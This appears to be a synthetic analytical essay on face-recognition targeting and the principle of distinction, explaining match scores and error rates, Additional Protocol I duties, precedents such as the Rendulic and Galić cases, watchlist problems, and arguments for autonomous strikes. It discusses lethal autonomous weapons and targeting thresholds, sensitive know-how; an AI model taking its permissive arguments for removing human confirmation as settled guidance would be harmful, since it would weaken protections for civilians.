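# Biometric Targeting and the Principle of Distinction in the Law of Armed Conflict

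## How face matching works and how its errors are counted

Biometric targeting means using an automated match of a person's face, or of another bodily trait such as gait, as a ground for attacking them in war. Zwanenburg (2026) notes in *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* that American and partner forces used biometrics widely in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that a match can feed either a human decision or an autonomous weapon. The law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules on how war is fought, forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets. Laboratories publish error rates for face recognition, but it is an open question whether error rates like these are compatible with those duties.

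Suppose a drone's camera picks out a man in ordinary clothes beside a parked car in a town, and the operator's screen displays the name of an armed group's commander with a similarity score of 0.81. Whether the man may be attacked depends on his legal status. Combatants are the members of a state's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains, and the enemy may attack them at any time unless they are out of the fight. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the hostilities. Members of organised armed groups fight for a non-state party, often without uniform, and on the prevailing view the other side may attack those whose standing role is to fight. An attacker doesn't need to know a uniformed soldier's name, but this man wears nothing that marks him as a fighter, so the case for attacking him rests largely on the name.

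### From the image to the name

According to the US National Academies' survey *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), face recognition algorithms consist of a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator.

The detector finds a face in the frame, then usually straightens, crops and shrinks it. The resulting image is typically between 112 by 112 and 256 by 256 pixels. At that size, pores and single hairs disappear, and the moles and scars that a human examiner would use to tell two similar men apart often disappear too.

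The feature extractor turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. In the 1960s, Woodrow Bledsoe's system used 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, between landmarks that a person marked by hand. The numbers in a modern template have no such plain meaning, because a neural network produces them. Developers train the network on labelled photographs, adjusting it until it gives similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. They rarely have training pictures from the place where the system will be used.

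The comparator takes two templates and outputs a single number, the similarity score, which measures how close they are. One common method treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures the angle between the two. For templates *a* and *b*, the cosine of that angle is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge.

Each developer picks its own scoring scale, so a score of 0.81 does not mean an 81% chance that the man is the commander. The National Academies list products that score from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of face recognition software, and its guide to them, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), gives the same warning. The meaning of a score depends on the developer, the algorithm and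 often the version, so an operator who has learned to trust 0.8 may have to learn a new threshold after an update. A low score can come from two different people or from one person and a blurred picture.

The system reports a match when the similarity score is above a threshold. The system's owner chooses the threshold, often on the vendor's recommendation.

A correct match shows only that two images are of the same person. A name or a label such as "commander" comes from a record that somebody attached to the stored photograph. If an informant gave the wrong name for that photograph, or if the man left the group last year, a strike based on a correct match can still kill a civilian, and that mistake would not be included in any of the software's error rates.

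### One person, a watchlist, or a class of object

In verification, the software compares a face with one stored template. For example, if an informant has said that a commander will be at a house at noon, the software compares a man seen there with the commander's template. In identification, the operator has no particular person in mind, so the software compares the man with every face on a watchlist, perhaps 500 of them, and returns those that score above the threshold.

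Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treated verification as a watchlist search with one person on the list. Identification is harder because a longer list gives a stranger more chances to resemble somebody on it. To correctly reject a passer-by who is on no list, verification needs one low score, while a search of 500 faces needs 500 low scores. The operator also starts with less evidence in identification. The informant's tip is evidence about the man by the car before anyone looks at his face, but an operator scanning a street with a drone has no such evidence.

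Besides the threshold, a search has a setting for the number of top matches to return (NPL, 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory). Police investigators usually set no threshold. The software returns, say, the 20 most similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is right. Such a search returns candidates whether or not the person is in the database, so its rate of false alerts is 100% by design, as the National Academies point out. If it were used to check every man in a town against a list of wanted men, it would return a closest match for each of them. The closest match is also not always the right person. When NIST searched a heavily blurred photograph against 12 million others, one algorithm ranked 15 strangers above the right person and another put the right person 42nd.

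Much of what armies call target recognition sorts objects into classes rather than identifying individuals. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models on military images with two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and the vehicle class grouped cars and buses with tanks. This let the researchers evaluate models trained on civilian pictures, but even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) uses drone photographs with seven labelled classes, including "soldier". *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same photographs and turns to thermal and night-time imagery.

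A class detector assigns a label such as "soldier" or "armed person" based on visible features such as clothing, equipment or the outline of a rifle. It can correctly detect a rifle without establishing whether the person is a lawful target, because civilians carry rifles in many places. But it might pick up something about what the person is doing at that moment, which a face match does not.

Lawyers also have a reason to distinguish identity from class. Autonomous weapons apply force by matching sensor data to a target profile. Article 36, a campaign group that wants a treaty on such weapons, describes this profile as a simplified representation of the intended target, such as a heat shape or a radar signature. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) contrasts two cases. In the first, an operator sends a weapon against a target chosen beforehand and can verify that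 target before launch. In the second, the operator sends a weapon to find members of a category, and the individual becomes known only afterwards. A drone carrying a watchlist falls between these cases because humans chose every name in advance, but the software selects the particular person in view by matching him to one of those names.

Loose use of the term "facial recognition" causes mistakes. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) notes that companies sometimes apply the term to tools that estimate age or sex from a face but identify nobody. The National Academies similarly complain that people quote the error rates in *Gender Shades*, a much-cited 2018 study of software that guessed whether a face was male or female, as if they described face recognition. Error rates for one kind of software do not apply to the other, and in 2023 NIST split its testing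 programme in two to keep recognition and analysis separate.

### Two errors and four rates

A false match occurs when a face matcher matches two different people, and a miss occurs when it fails to match a person with their own stored picture. Laboratories count both errors per comparison or per search. The definitions below follow NIST's.

| Task | Wrong match | Missed match |
| --- | --- | --- |
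| Verification | False match rate: of comparisons between two different people, the share that score at or above the threshold | False non-match rate: of comparisons of one person with himself or herself, the share that score below it |
| Identification | False alert rate: of searches of people who are not on the watchlist, the share that return anyone | Miss rate: of searches of people who are on the watchlist, the share that fail to return the right entry |

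(NIST's formal names for the two search rates are the false positive identification rate and the false negative identification rate.)

Tests measure the false alert rate only on people who are not on the watchlist, and the miss rate only on people who are. If the software mistakes one man on the watchlist for another, the test therefore records a miss but no false alert, even though the operator sees the wrong name on the screen.

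NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, by the fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara, explains how the agency measures error rates for single comparisons. The agency runs the software on many pairs of images and separates the scores for pairs of the same person from the scores for pairs of different people. Here is an invented example with twenty pairs.

| Pairs | Similarity scores, highest first |
| --- | --- |
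| Same person | 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.47 |
| Different people | 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.11 |

The results then depend on where the owner puts the threshold:

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Share of all 20 answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 3 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 80% |
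| 0.80 | 0 in 10 | 5 in 10 | 75% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 eliminates all three false matches but increases the misses from one to five. Ten comparisons are far too few to show that the false match rate at 0.80 is zero. No threshold eliminates both errors, because one pair of strangers scores 0.72 and three of the same-person pairs score less than that. Better software would move the two rows of scores further apart, but with any given software, the owner can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

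The right trade-off depends on the use. Fiumara suggests that a phone might reasonably unlock for the wrong person once in 10,000 attempts, but that the same rate at a busy airport could cause many disruptions a day.

The last column of the table shows what people usually mean by "accuracy". It is identical at settings of 0.50 and 0.70, yet the algorithm matches three in ten strangers with somebody else at 0.50 and one in ten at 0.70. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, says that no single percentage can describe the accuracy of such an algorithm and that a reader needs both rates.

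A claim of "99% accurate" is even less informative without a description of the test set. If a test has 990 pairs of images of the same person and 10 pairs of different people, software that always declares a match is 99% accurate, but its false match rate is 100%. With those proportions reversed, software that never declares a match is also 99% accurate.

The false match rate also depends on which strangers are compared. A test that pairs young women with old men will produce few false matches, because those faces are easy to tell apart. NIST's guide therefore calls for pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity, which are closer to the people a drone would observe over a single district. Picture quality matters at least as much. The National Academies' headline figure, that leading algorithms return the right entry in 99.9% of searches, comes from posed photographs. It also covers only searches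 for people who were in the database, so it does not measure how often a stranger triggers a match.

Some images never receive a score because the camera fails to capture a face or the software finds nothing usable in the picture. A test that excludes these images will give a lower miss rate than an operator would see in the field.

### What each error does to the man by the car

If the software mistakes a shopkeeper for the commander, the operator may kill a civilian, whereas if it fails to recognize the commander, he drives away. Because the false match is the error that directly endangers civilians, the false match rate and the false alert rate are the first figures to ask for when the software checks faces against a list of people to attack.

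A person falsely matched to a target may be a civilian or another fighter from the same group, whom the attacker could lawfully have attacked anyway. Laboratory error rates do not separate these outcomes. False matches occur mostly between people who look alike, such as relatives. The National Academies describe a test in which NIST put a photograph of one adult sister among 12 million unrelated faces and searched with a photograph of the other. Every algorithm returned the sister as the closest match. A high enough threshold could have rejected her, though it would not have helped with identical twins. A commander's brothers and cousins are more likely than most people to be near his house, so the people the software is most likely to confuse with him may also be the ones on camera.

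Misses can also harm civilians, though less directly, because a commander who escapes may go on to order attacks on them. The two errors have the opposite effects when the list holds people to be spared. If a force enrols a hospital's staff so that its drones will hold fire when they recognise one of them, a miss takes that protection away from a nurse, while a false match shields a fighter. The cautious setting for that list is therefore a low threshold.

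## What the law requires of an attacker who may be mistaken

Any threshold strict enough to eliminate false matches also rejects true ones, so anyone who attacks based on a face match accepts some risk of killing the wrong person. The law of armed conflict tolerates some of that risk, but lawyers disagree about how much. Most argue from the text of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

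### The treaty rules and the states outside the treaty

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and they may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 applies this principle to attacks. Attackers may not make civilians "the object of attack" unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the hostilities.

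Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or tactic that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The article's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

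Article 50(1) deals with doubt. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian".

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid incidental harm to civilians or at least minimise it, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The duty to cancel continues after launch. If a better camera angle shows a drone operator that the man being targeted is someone else, the operator must call off the strike if the missile can still be steered away.

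The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined, and Zwanenburg notes that Israel too reportedly uses biometrics extensively. The drafters also wrote the Protocol mainly for wars between states, but the commander in the example belongs to an armed group.

Customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, covers much of this gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, published a study of these rules in 2005. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* pairs the treaty rules with their customary counterparts, including those on distinction, indiscriminate attacks, and the duties to verify targets and cancel attacks. The law is less settled on cases where a person's status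 is in doubt. The ICRC traces the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol and otherwise asks attackers to assess whether there are enough indicators to justify an attack. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) finds no clearly established customary rule on the point.

### Why an honest mistake may be lawful

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The Protocol does not define "feasible", but later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons explain it as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Article 57 therefore imposes a duty of conduct. Compliance depends on what the attackers did to find out whom they were attacking, and a mistaken identification does not by itself put them in breach. An operator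 who makes every reasonable check and still kills the commander's brother may have broken no rule. Firing at a blurred face without checking neglects the duty, even if the person killed turns out to be the commander.

The classic precedent is the Hostages case, which an American tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the facts, as they appeared to him at the time, could support his decision. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons in the Texas National Security Review, states that the resulting "Rendulic rule" is to judge commanders on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Rendulic had misjudged an army's movements and destroyed property,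 so his case applies to mistaken identity only by analogy.

In 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. His troops had sniped at and shelled civilians, and the judges had to decide when an attacker should have recognised a person as a civilian. They held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex could all bear on whether that belief was reasonable. But to secure a conviction, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have taken the victim for a combatant, and that the attacker had acted intentionally or recklessly rather than just negligently.

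A state can be liable for carelessness that would not be enough to convict any individual of a crime. In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body, ruled on an air raid in which Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele dropped cluster bombs near a school. The Commission did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It noted the inexperience of the pilots and of the people who programmed their aiming computers. Of the decisions discussed here, this one is the most directly relevant to a force that deploys face recognition software with untrained operators.

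In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on attacks against named targets in a case about the army's killing of suspected militants. It treated them as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The court held that before a strike, the army needs thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities. The burden of proof on the attacker is heavy, though the court gave no figure for how certain the army must be. It also required an independent investigation after each strike that covers how precisely the army identified its target.

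### When trusting the tool is the fault

The Rendulic rule protects commanders who rely on the information reasonably available to them, which can include information about their tools. If a force's own tests show that at dusk its software matches one stranger in fifty to somebody on the watchlist, people planning a strike at dusk can hardly defend themselves by saying they relied on the match alone. If the operator never saw the test results, the fault may lie with the commander who had them, because Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as to those who decide on it.

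A force that has never tested its software is in no better position. Zwanenburg (2021), in *Know Thy Enemy*, reads the duty to do everything feasible as including a reasonable effort to discover relevant information. He follows the British military lawyer William Boothby, who says an attacker using biometrics should probably take reasonably available steps to check that the sources of the identification are reliable and the equipment is working. If it is reasonably easy, the attacker should probably also check that no malfunction, interference or spoofing has corrupted the result.

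Boothby's argument also supports using the technology. On his view, doing everything feasible includes obtaining all the biometric data reasonably available to confirm that a person is a lawful target, so a force with good software could break the law by not using it. But the duty arises only if the force has already enrolled people in the area and can capture usable images from a distance. Zwanenburg adds that feasibility depends on whether another unit needs the equipment more urgently, how quickly it works relative to how soon the target will disappear, and how accurate it is in the prevailing dust, fog or heat.

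A force can also write conditions like these into its permission to use a system. Zwanenburg borrows an example from the human rights lawyer Daragh Murray, in which a force assesses face recognition before deploying it and concludes that the risk of false positives is acceptable by day but not at night. The force can then restrict the system to daylight. An operator who uses it at night anyway would find it hard to argue that a resulting mistake was honest.

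The attacker's duty is harder to determine when the weapon itself provides a poor view. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law asks less of distant attackers. On this view, an infantryman clearing a trench who hears a wounded man scream has to spare him, while the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench cannot tell that the man is wounded and need not spare him. The ICRC replies, in effect, that attackers choose their weapons. The limits of an autonomous weapon do not excuse an attacker who had another weapon available that would have let a person look again or intervene before the strike. The treaty text favours the ICRC, at least where the alternative was feasible, since Article 57 covers the choice of means as well as their use. A force that could have flown its drone closer, or waited until the target turned his head, cannot use the poor image as an excuse.

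### How much doubt is too much

Even after every feasible check, some doubt will usually remain. Read literally, Article 50(1) would then forbid the attack, and few attacks on people out of uniform could be lawful. Zwanenburg adopts a looser reading from the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Eric Widmar, under which doubt bars an attack only if it would cause a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances to question the person's status. The Galić judges used similar language. On this reading, a less reliable identification leaves more doubt, and Zwanenburg warns that a biometric match alone may not be enough. The warning rests partly on a 2004 survey that rated faces and gait as relatively indistinctive. The survey predates the neural networks in today's software, so it is poor evidence about current face recognition, but the legal point about reliability still holds.

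The "reasonable attacker" standard is easiest to apply where soldiers share an idea of what a sensible colleague would do. Soldiers have much less shared experience with similarity scores, so a force that fields the software ought to train its operators to interpret them.

Stricter readings of the law require more positive evidence before the attacker fires. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is generally permissive about autonomous weapons, but it takes a stricter reading for people without uniforms or other distinctive signs. It says that distinction often requires attackers to hold fire until such people commit violent acts or otherwise take a direct part in hostilities, and that a conservative targeting programme would require conclusive evidence. On this approach, a name on a screen would rarely be enough to justify killing the man by the car, who is only standing there.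 Lawyers who accept membership of an armed group as grounds for attack would disagree.

Others would let the required certainty vary with the stakes. Vestner allows different levels depending on the situation, the target and the possible collateral damage. Each level implies a ratio between the harm of a mistaken killing and the value of a successful one. Let *A* be the value of killing the right man, *H* the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, and *p* the probability that this is the right man. The strike breaks even when *pA* = (1 − *p*)*H*, which gives *p* = *H*/(*A* + *H*). If *A* and *H* are equal, the attacker needs to be 50% sure. A requirement of 80% implies that a mistaken killing weighs four times as much as a successful one, and a requirement of 99% implies 99 times as much.

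No treaty contains this formula. Because the required *p* falls as *A* rises, it would also give a shopkeeper who resembles a general less protection than one who resembles a corporal, yet Article 50(1) has no exception for important targets. Proportionality does weigh military advantage against civilian harm, but it applies to harm incidental to an attack on a lawful target, and here the lawfulness of the target is in doubt. The importance of a target and the urgency of the situation fit better under Article 57, where they affect which checks are feasible. A commander about to disappear into a tunnel may justify fewer checks, but that doesn't mean the attacker may fire with more doubt remaining.

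The United States has changed its position on the legal presumption of civilian status. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, as first published in 2015, stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* records that in July 2023 the Department revised the section on assessing information before an attack and added one on feasible precautions to verify targets. The Manual now recognises a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". The Department does not appear to have published a later edition.

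Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) describes this as reversing a long-standing view that such a presumption was neither legally required nor operationally advisable. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, argued that the presumption already reflected American practice, but another Articles of War post on the *2023 DOD Manual Revision* questioned his evidence.

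The update may change little in practice for an attacker who has a face match. The quoted words do not specify how strongly the information must indicate a military target. When the Department of Defense released the update, it stressed that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments of what they know at the time. Lawfare similarly noted that the presumption's effect depends on how decision-makers may overcome it.

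It also depends on who is there to object. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses the Department under Secretary Pete Hegseth of removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that were meant to limit civilian harm. Those changes do not alter the Manual's wording, but they may leave fewer people to insist that it be followed.

### Whether to set a number

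None of the treaty provisions or judgments above gives a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. US presidential guidance from 2013 on strikes outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the target was present, but it was policy rather than law and also gave no figure.

Vestner argues that software will require armed forces to decide what level of certainty counts as the absence of doubt. A program cannot apply the word "doubt" until somebody converts it into a value, which is possible because doubt is a kind of uncertainty and can be expressed as a probability. Vestner suggests 80% as an example and 50% as the lowest possible figure, because below that the attacker would be more unsure than sure. Vestner cites no treaty, judgment or military manual for either number.

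The ICRC rejects the whole approach because it considers judgements about a person's status too contextual and qualitative to reduce to numerical values in a target profile. Its example is a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he is stealing for profit but may be attacked if he is stealing to help the enemy, and a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

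A numerical threshold for certainty would make two operators with the same evidence less likely to reach opposite decisions. Investigators could compare what an operator believed with a standard fixed before the strike, and engineers could test systems against it. The word "reasonable" offers little of this, and a commander can interpret it more loosely after the strike.

But the figures proposed so far are hard to reconcile with Article 50(1). If a force struck 100 people, each at exactly 80% certainty, and its estimates were sound, it should expect to have misidentified 20 of them. Few people would describe that as an absence of doubt. At 50% certainty, the force should expect to have misidentified half of them.

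Much of the evidence, such as an informant's word or an old watchlist entry, also has no measured error rate. An overall figure of 80% would combine measurements with guesses without showing how much of it was guesswork. Operators might also mistake it for the similarity score or for one minus the false match rate.

Finally, an operator may treat a threshold, such as 80%, as permission to fire. Article 57 would still require another look above that threshold if it took only ten seconds and had no drawbacks. Armies could reduce this danger by using the number only as a minimum, below which nobody may fire, and still requiring verification above it. Even then, the minimum would have to be much higher than 50%.

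### An unlawful weapon and an unlawful attack

The law has separate rules for weapons and attacks, so an unlawful strike with a face-matching drone does not make the drone an unlawful weapon. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Long-range rockets too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city are the usual example. An attack can be indiscriminate even with an accurate weapon, as when a soldier fires a rifle into a crowd without picking a target.

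Under the ICRC's test, an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances, and its user must be able to understand, predict and explain what it does. The ICRC considers systems that keep learning after launch likely to fail. A typical face matcher need not learn in the field, so its developers can measure how it behaves before deployment. But nobody can say in plain words why its neural network gave two faces a score of 0.81. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on whether "explain" means giving reasons for each match or knowing how often, and in what conditions, matches are wrong.

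The only test in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission, and the article argues that even expected mistakes need not make its use unlawful. In its example, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside and is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Since both weapons are directed at the command centre and the drone would kill fewer civilians, the article concludes that the attacker may use the drone and must prefer it to the bomb.

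The conclusion depends on treating the whole operation as one attack on the building, with the janitors as incidental casualties. The ICRC, however, holds that an autonomous weapon makes a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, and that the law applies to each attack. On this view, a drone that shoots a janitor has attacked a civilian, and he cannot be counted as an incidental casualty of an attack on the nearby headquarters.

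Whichever side is right about the command centre, the argument does not apply to the man by the car. If he is a shopkeeper, the strike has hit no military objective, so his death cannot be incidental to an attack on a lawful target. The attacker must argue instead that the belief about him was reasonable and the checks were adequate. For a drone sent out with a watchlist, that defence would have to cover everyone the drone might match, since the ICRC expects commanders to assess the lawfulness of all possible strikes before they activate the system.

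### Reviewing the weapon before use

Under Article 36, states must carry out part of this inquiry before they use a new weapon. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because the rule covers "some" circumstances, reviewers could approve a face-matching weapon for use by day at short range and forbid it in other conditions.

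Whether states outside the Protocol have the same duty is disputed. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law contains no rule on weapons reviews, but the organisation's later guide to Article 36 says that the requirement arguably applies to all states, because a state forbidden to use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. As Zwanenburg recounts, several delegations at a 2016 meeting on autonomous weapons called reviews a customary obligation. Schmitt agrees, but the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja concluded in 2018 that no such rule had yet formed. A customary rule requires states to act out of a belief that the law compels them, and the ICRC's reasoning shows only why a careful state would review its weapons. The United States reviews its weapons under its own regulations, so the dispute matters less for its forces.

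Zwanenburg argues that biometrics alone falls outside Article 36. A face matcher is not a weapon, because it cannot injure anyone or destroy anything, and it supports attacks without being a way of conducting them. Zwanenburg also knows of no state that has reviewed biometrics under the article. But a state that builds biometrics into a new weapon must review that weapon.

The last part of this is easier to accept than the first. Most states keep their weapons reviews secret, so the absence of known reviews is weak evidence of what they think the law requires. One of the definitions of "method of warfare" that Zwanenburg quotes also covers the choice of targets. An army's practice of choosing targets by face match could meet that definition even if the software runs on an ordinary laptop.

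If Zwanenburg is right, the duty to review depends on where an army installs the software. The matcher would have to pass a review if it were installed in a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target. It would not need one if it ran on a tablet that shows a name to a human drone pilot, even with the same false match rate. With the tablet, the verification duty in Article 57 would still apply to every strike, but no rule would oblige anyone to examine the software before the first strike.

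The ICRC holds that a state must repeat its review of a weapon if a later modification alters how the weapon functions or affects its results, and it gives changes caused by machine learning as an example. A vendor's update that rescales the similarity scores but leaves the match threshold unchanged would seem to require a new review, because the system might now match people whom the old version rejected.

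## The legal dispute over whether a face match can justify an attack

Even if the software correctly identifies the man by the car as the commander, the operator still has to decide whether the law permits an attack on him at that moment. That depends on his status, which someone determined and recorded earlier, and on what he is doing now. How much the match helps depends on which legal category he belongs to.

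### Four people the software might recognise

A face match hardly matters when the target is a uniformed soldier, because an attacker may lawfully strike him whoever he is. It matters more when an officer is eating dinner in civilian clothes. He is still a combatant, but without the uniform an attacker would need to know who he is. A match could also prevent an attack on an enemy medic whose armband was hidden under a coat, if the attacking force had already enrolled his face in its database.

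A face match matters most when the target is a member of an organised armed group who wears no uniform. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities calls his standing role as a fighter a "continuous combat function". Because this role isn't visible in his face or clothes, analysts have to establish it beforehand from intercepted calls, captured papers or informants. The match links the man on the screen to that evidence. On the prevailing view, the attacker may then strike him even when he is not fighting.

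Lawyers still disagree about what role a person must have in an armed group before he can lawfully be attacked. Under the ICRC's guidance, a group's recruiters and financiers remain civilians unless they also fight, while critics of the guidance would treat membership of the armed wing as enough. A correct face match to a bookkeeper in the armed wing could therefore support an attack under the critics' reading but not under the ICRC's.

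The strike on the man by the car is justified only if he is the person in the file, the file is right that he had a fighting role, and he still has that role. He also must not have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight. Face recognition tests measure only whether the face belongs to the person in the file.

A farmer who helps a mortar team on some nights loses his protection from attack while he takes part, including on the way to the firing point and back, and regains it once he is home. If a drone recognises him at the market the next morning, even a perfect match gives the operator no ground to attack. If the drone finds him loading the mortar, his conduct is sufficient ground and no face match is needed.

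Much participation in hostilities is hard to see. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the military ethicist Nathan Wood lists acting as a lookout, carrying supplies to fighters and calling in mortar fire by mobile phone. A man directing mortars by phone looks much the same as a man making a personal call. An operator who has just read that the man helped a mortar team last month may be quicker to assume that he is directing mortars now.

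Repeated matches could still change the farmer's legal position. If the software matched his face at the firing point on twelve nights, an analyst might reasonably conclude that he belongs to the team, provided the software was right on most of those nights. If it had mistaken his cousins for him on eight of them, the analyst would be treating several occasional helpers as one full-time fighter.

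Finally, the commander may be wounded or surrendering. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as hors de combat (out of the fight). This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

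A commander lying unconscious beside the car can produce the same similarity score as one reaching for a rifle, or perhaps a higher one because he is still. Attacking him while he is unconscious would be unlawful even though the match is correct, so a more accurate face matcher would not prevent the strike.

### What a perfect matcher would inherit from its watchlist

Suppose a force has 500 people on its watchlist and 50 of them do not belong there. A perfect matcher would never match a passer-by to someone on the list, but it would recognise those 50 whenever a camera captured their faces clearly. If they came into view as often as everyone else on the list, and the force struck on the match alone, one strike in ten would hit someone it had no right to attack.

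The real share could be higher, because people who do not know they are on a list have no reason to hide from drones, whereas commanders usually do.

Better face-matching software can also make errors in a target list more dangerous. A matcher that recognises only half the people on its list would spot a wrongly listed man about half the time, while a perfect one would spot him every time. A force that upgrades its matcher therefore has more reason to check its list.

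Analysts may have put the wrong name to a photograph or listed an armed group's bookkeeper as a fighter. Software may have proposed some of the names, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. Over time, the list can also come to include people who no longer fight, and it is unlawful to attack someone as punishment for what he did before he left the group.

Sharing lists between allies adds another difficulty, because a match can arrive without the reasons for the entry. Zwanenburg describes "ping and ring" networks, in which one state sends biometric data to another, which searches its own database. If there is a match, the first state gets a reference number and a contact, and has to ask separately for anything else. This limits how much personal data the states exchange, but an operator who doesn't call the contact can't know whether the ally enrolled the man as a commander,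 as a detainee it later released or as a witness.

An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target therefore has to check the person's file as well as the face match. For a planned strike that may be easy, since analysts can review the file days in advance. When a drone searches a district for anyone on a list of 500, there is no time for that review after a match, so the force would have to review all 500 files before launch and keep them current during the flight.

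### The case for using a match

Lawyers who defend face matching in targeting argue that no rule forbids it in principle. They say the law of armed conflict applies to new technology as it does to old, and that because almost any military equipment can be used in an unlawful attack, face matching should be judged by how forces would normally use it. They expect a match to be one piece of intelligence among several. Used this way, they argue, it could help soldiers tell fighters from civilians in a crowd and spare an agent the danger of getting close enough to confirm a target by eye.

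These lawyers accept that a face match does not justify attacking a civilian who fights only occasionally. They also accept that using software that is too unreliable could breach the attacker's duty of care, and that a mistaken strike might then count as indiscriminate.

The lawyers test their view on two operations. In the first, an elite unit is on the ground to kill a particular person. A drone scans the area, its software matches the target's face, and the unit's commander gives the order to fire. In the second, an armed drone is sent to kill a particular woman when she is alone in a secluded place. It finds her, confirms her face and attacks with no further human decision. In both, the lawyers assume that the target is lawful, the need to act is imminent, the attack will not cause excessive harm to others, and nothing short of killing would remove the threat.

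On these assumptions, they see no legal difference between the operations if the unit fires as soon as it receives the match. Human involvement makes a difference only if someone checks the target's identity. A person could review the match before the drone passes it on, or the soldiers could look for themselves before they fire. Either check takes time and may expose the soldiers to danger. The lawyers say that doubt about the target's identity may mean calling off the attack if the threat isn't immediate and another chance is likely.

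These lawyers also expect human checks to become less valuable. If the software has good images and matches faces more accurately than people, whose accuracy the lawyers put at 97.53%, they see little need for a person to confirm the match, especially when time is short. Software also doesn't get tired or frightened, as people in combat do. Once it outperforms people in field conditions too, the lawyers see no logical reason to prefer human confirmation.

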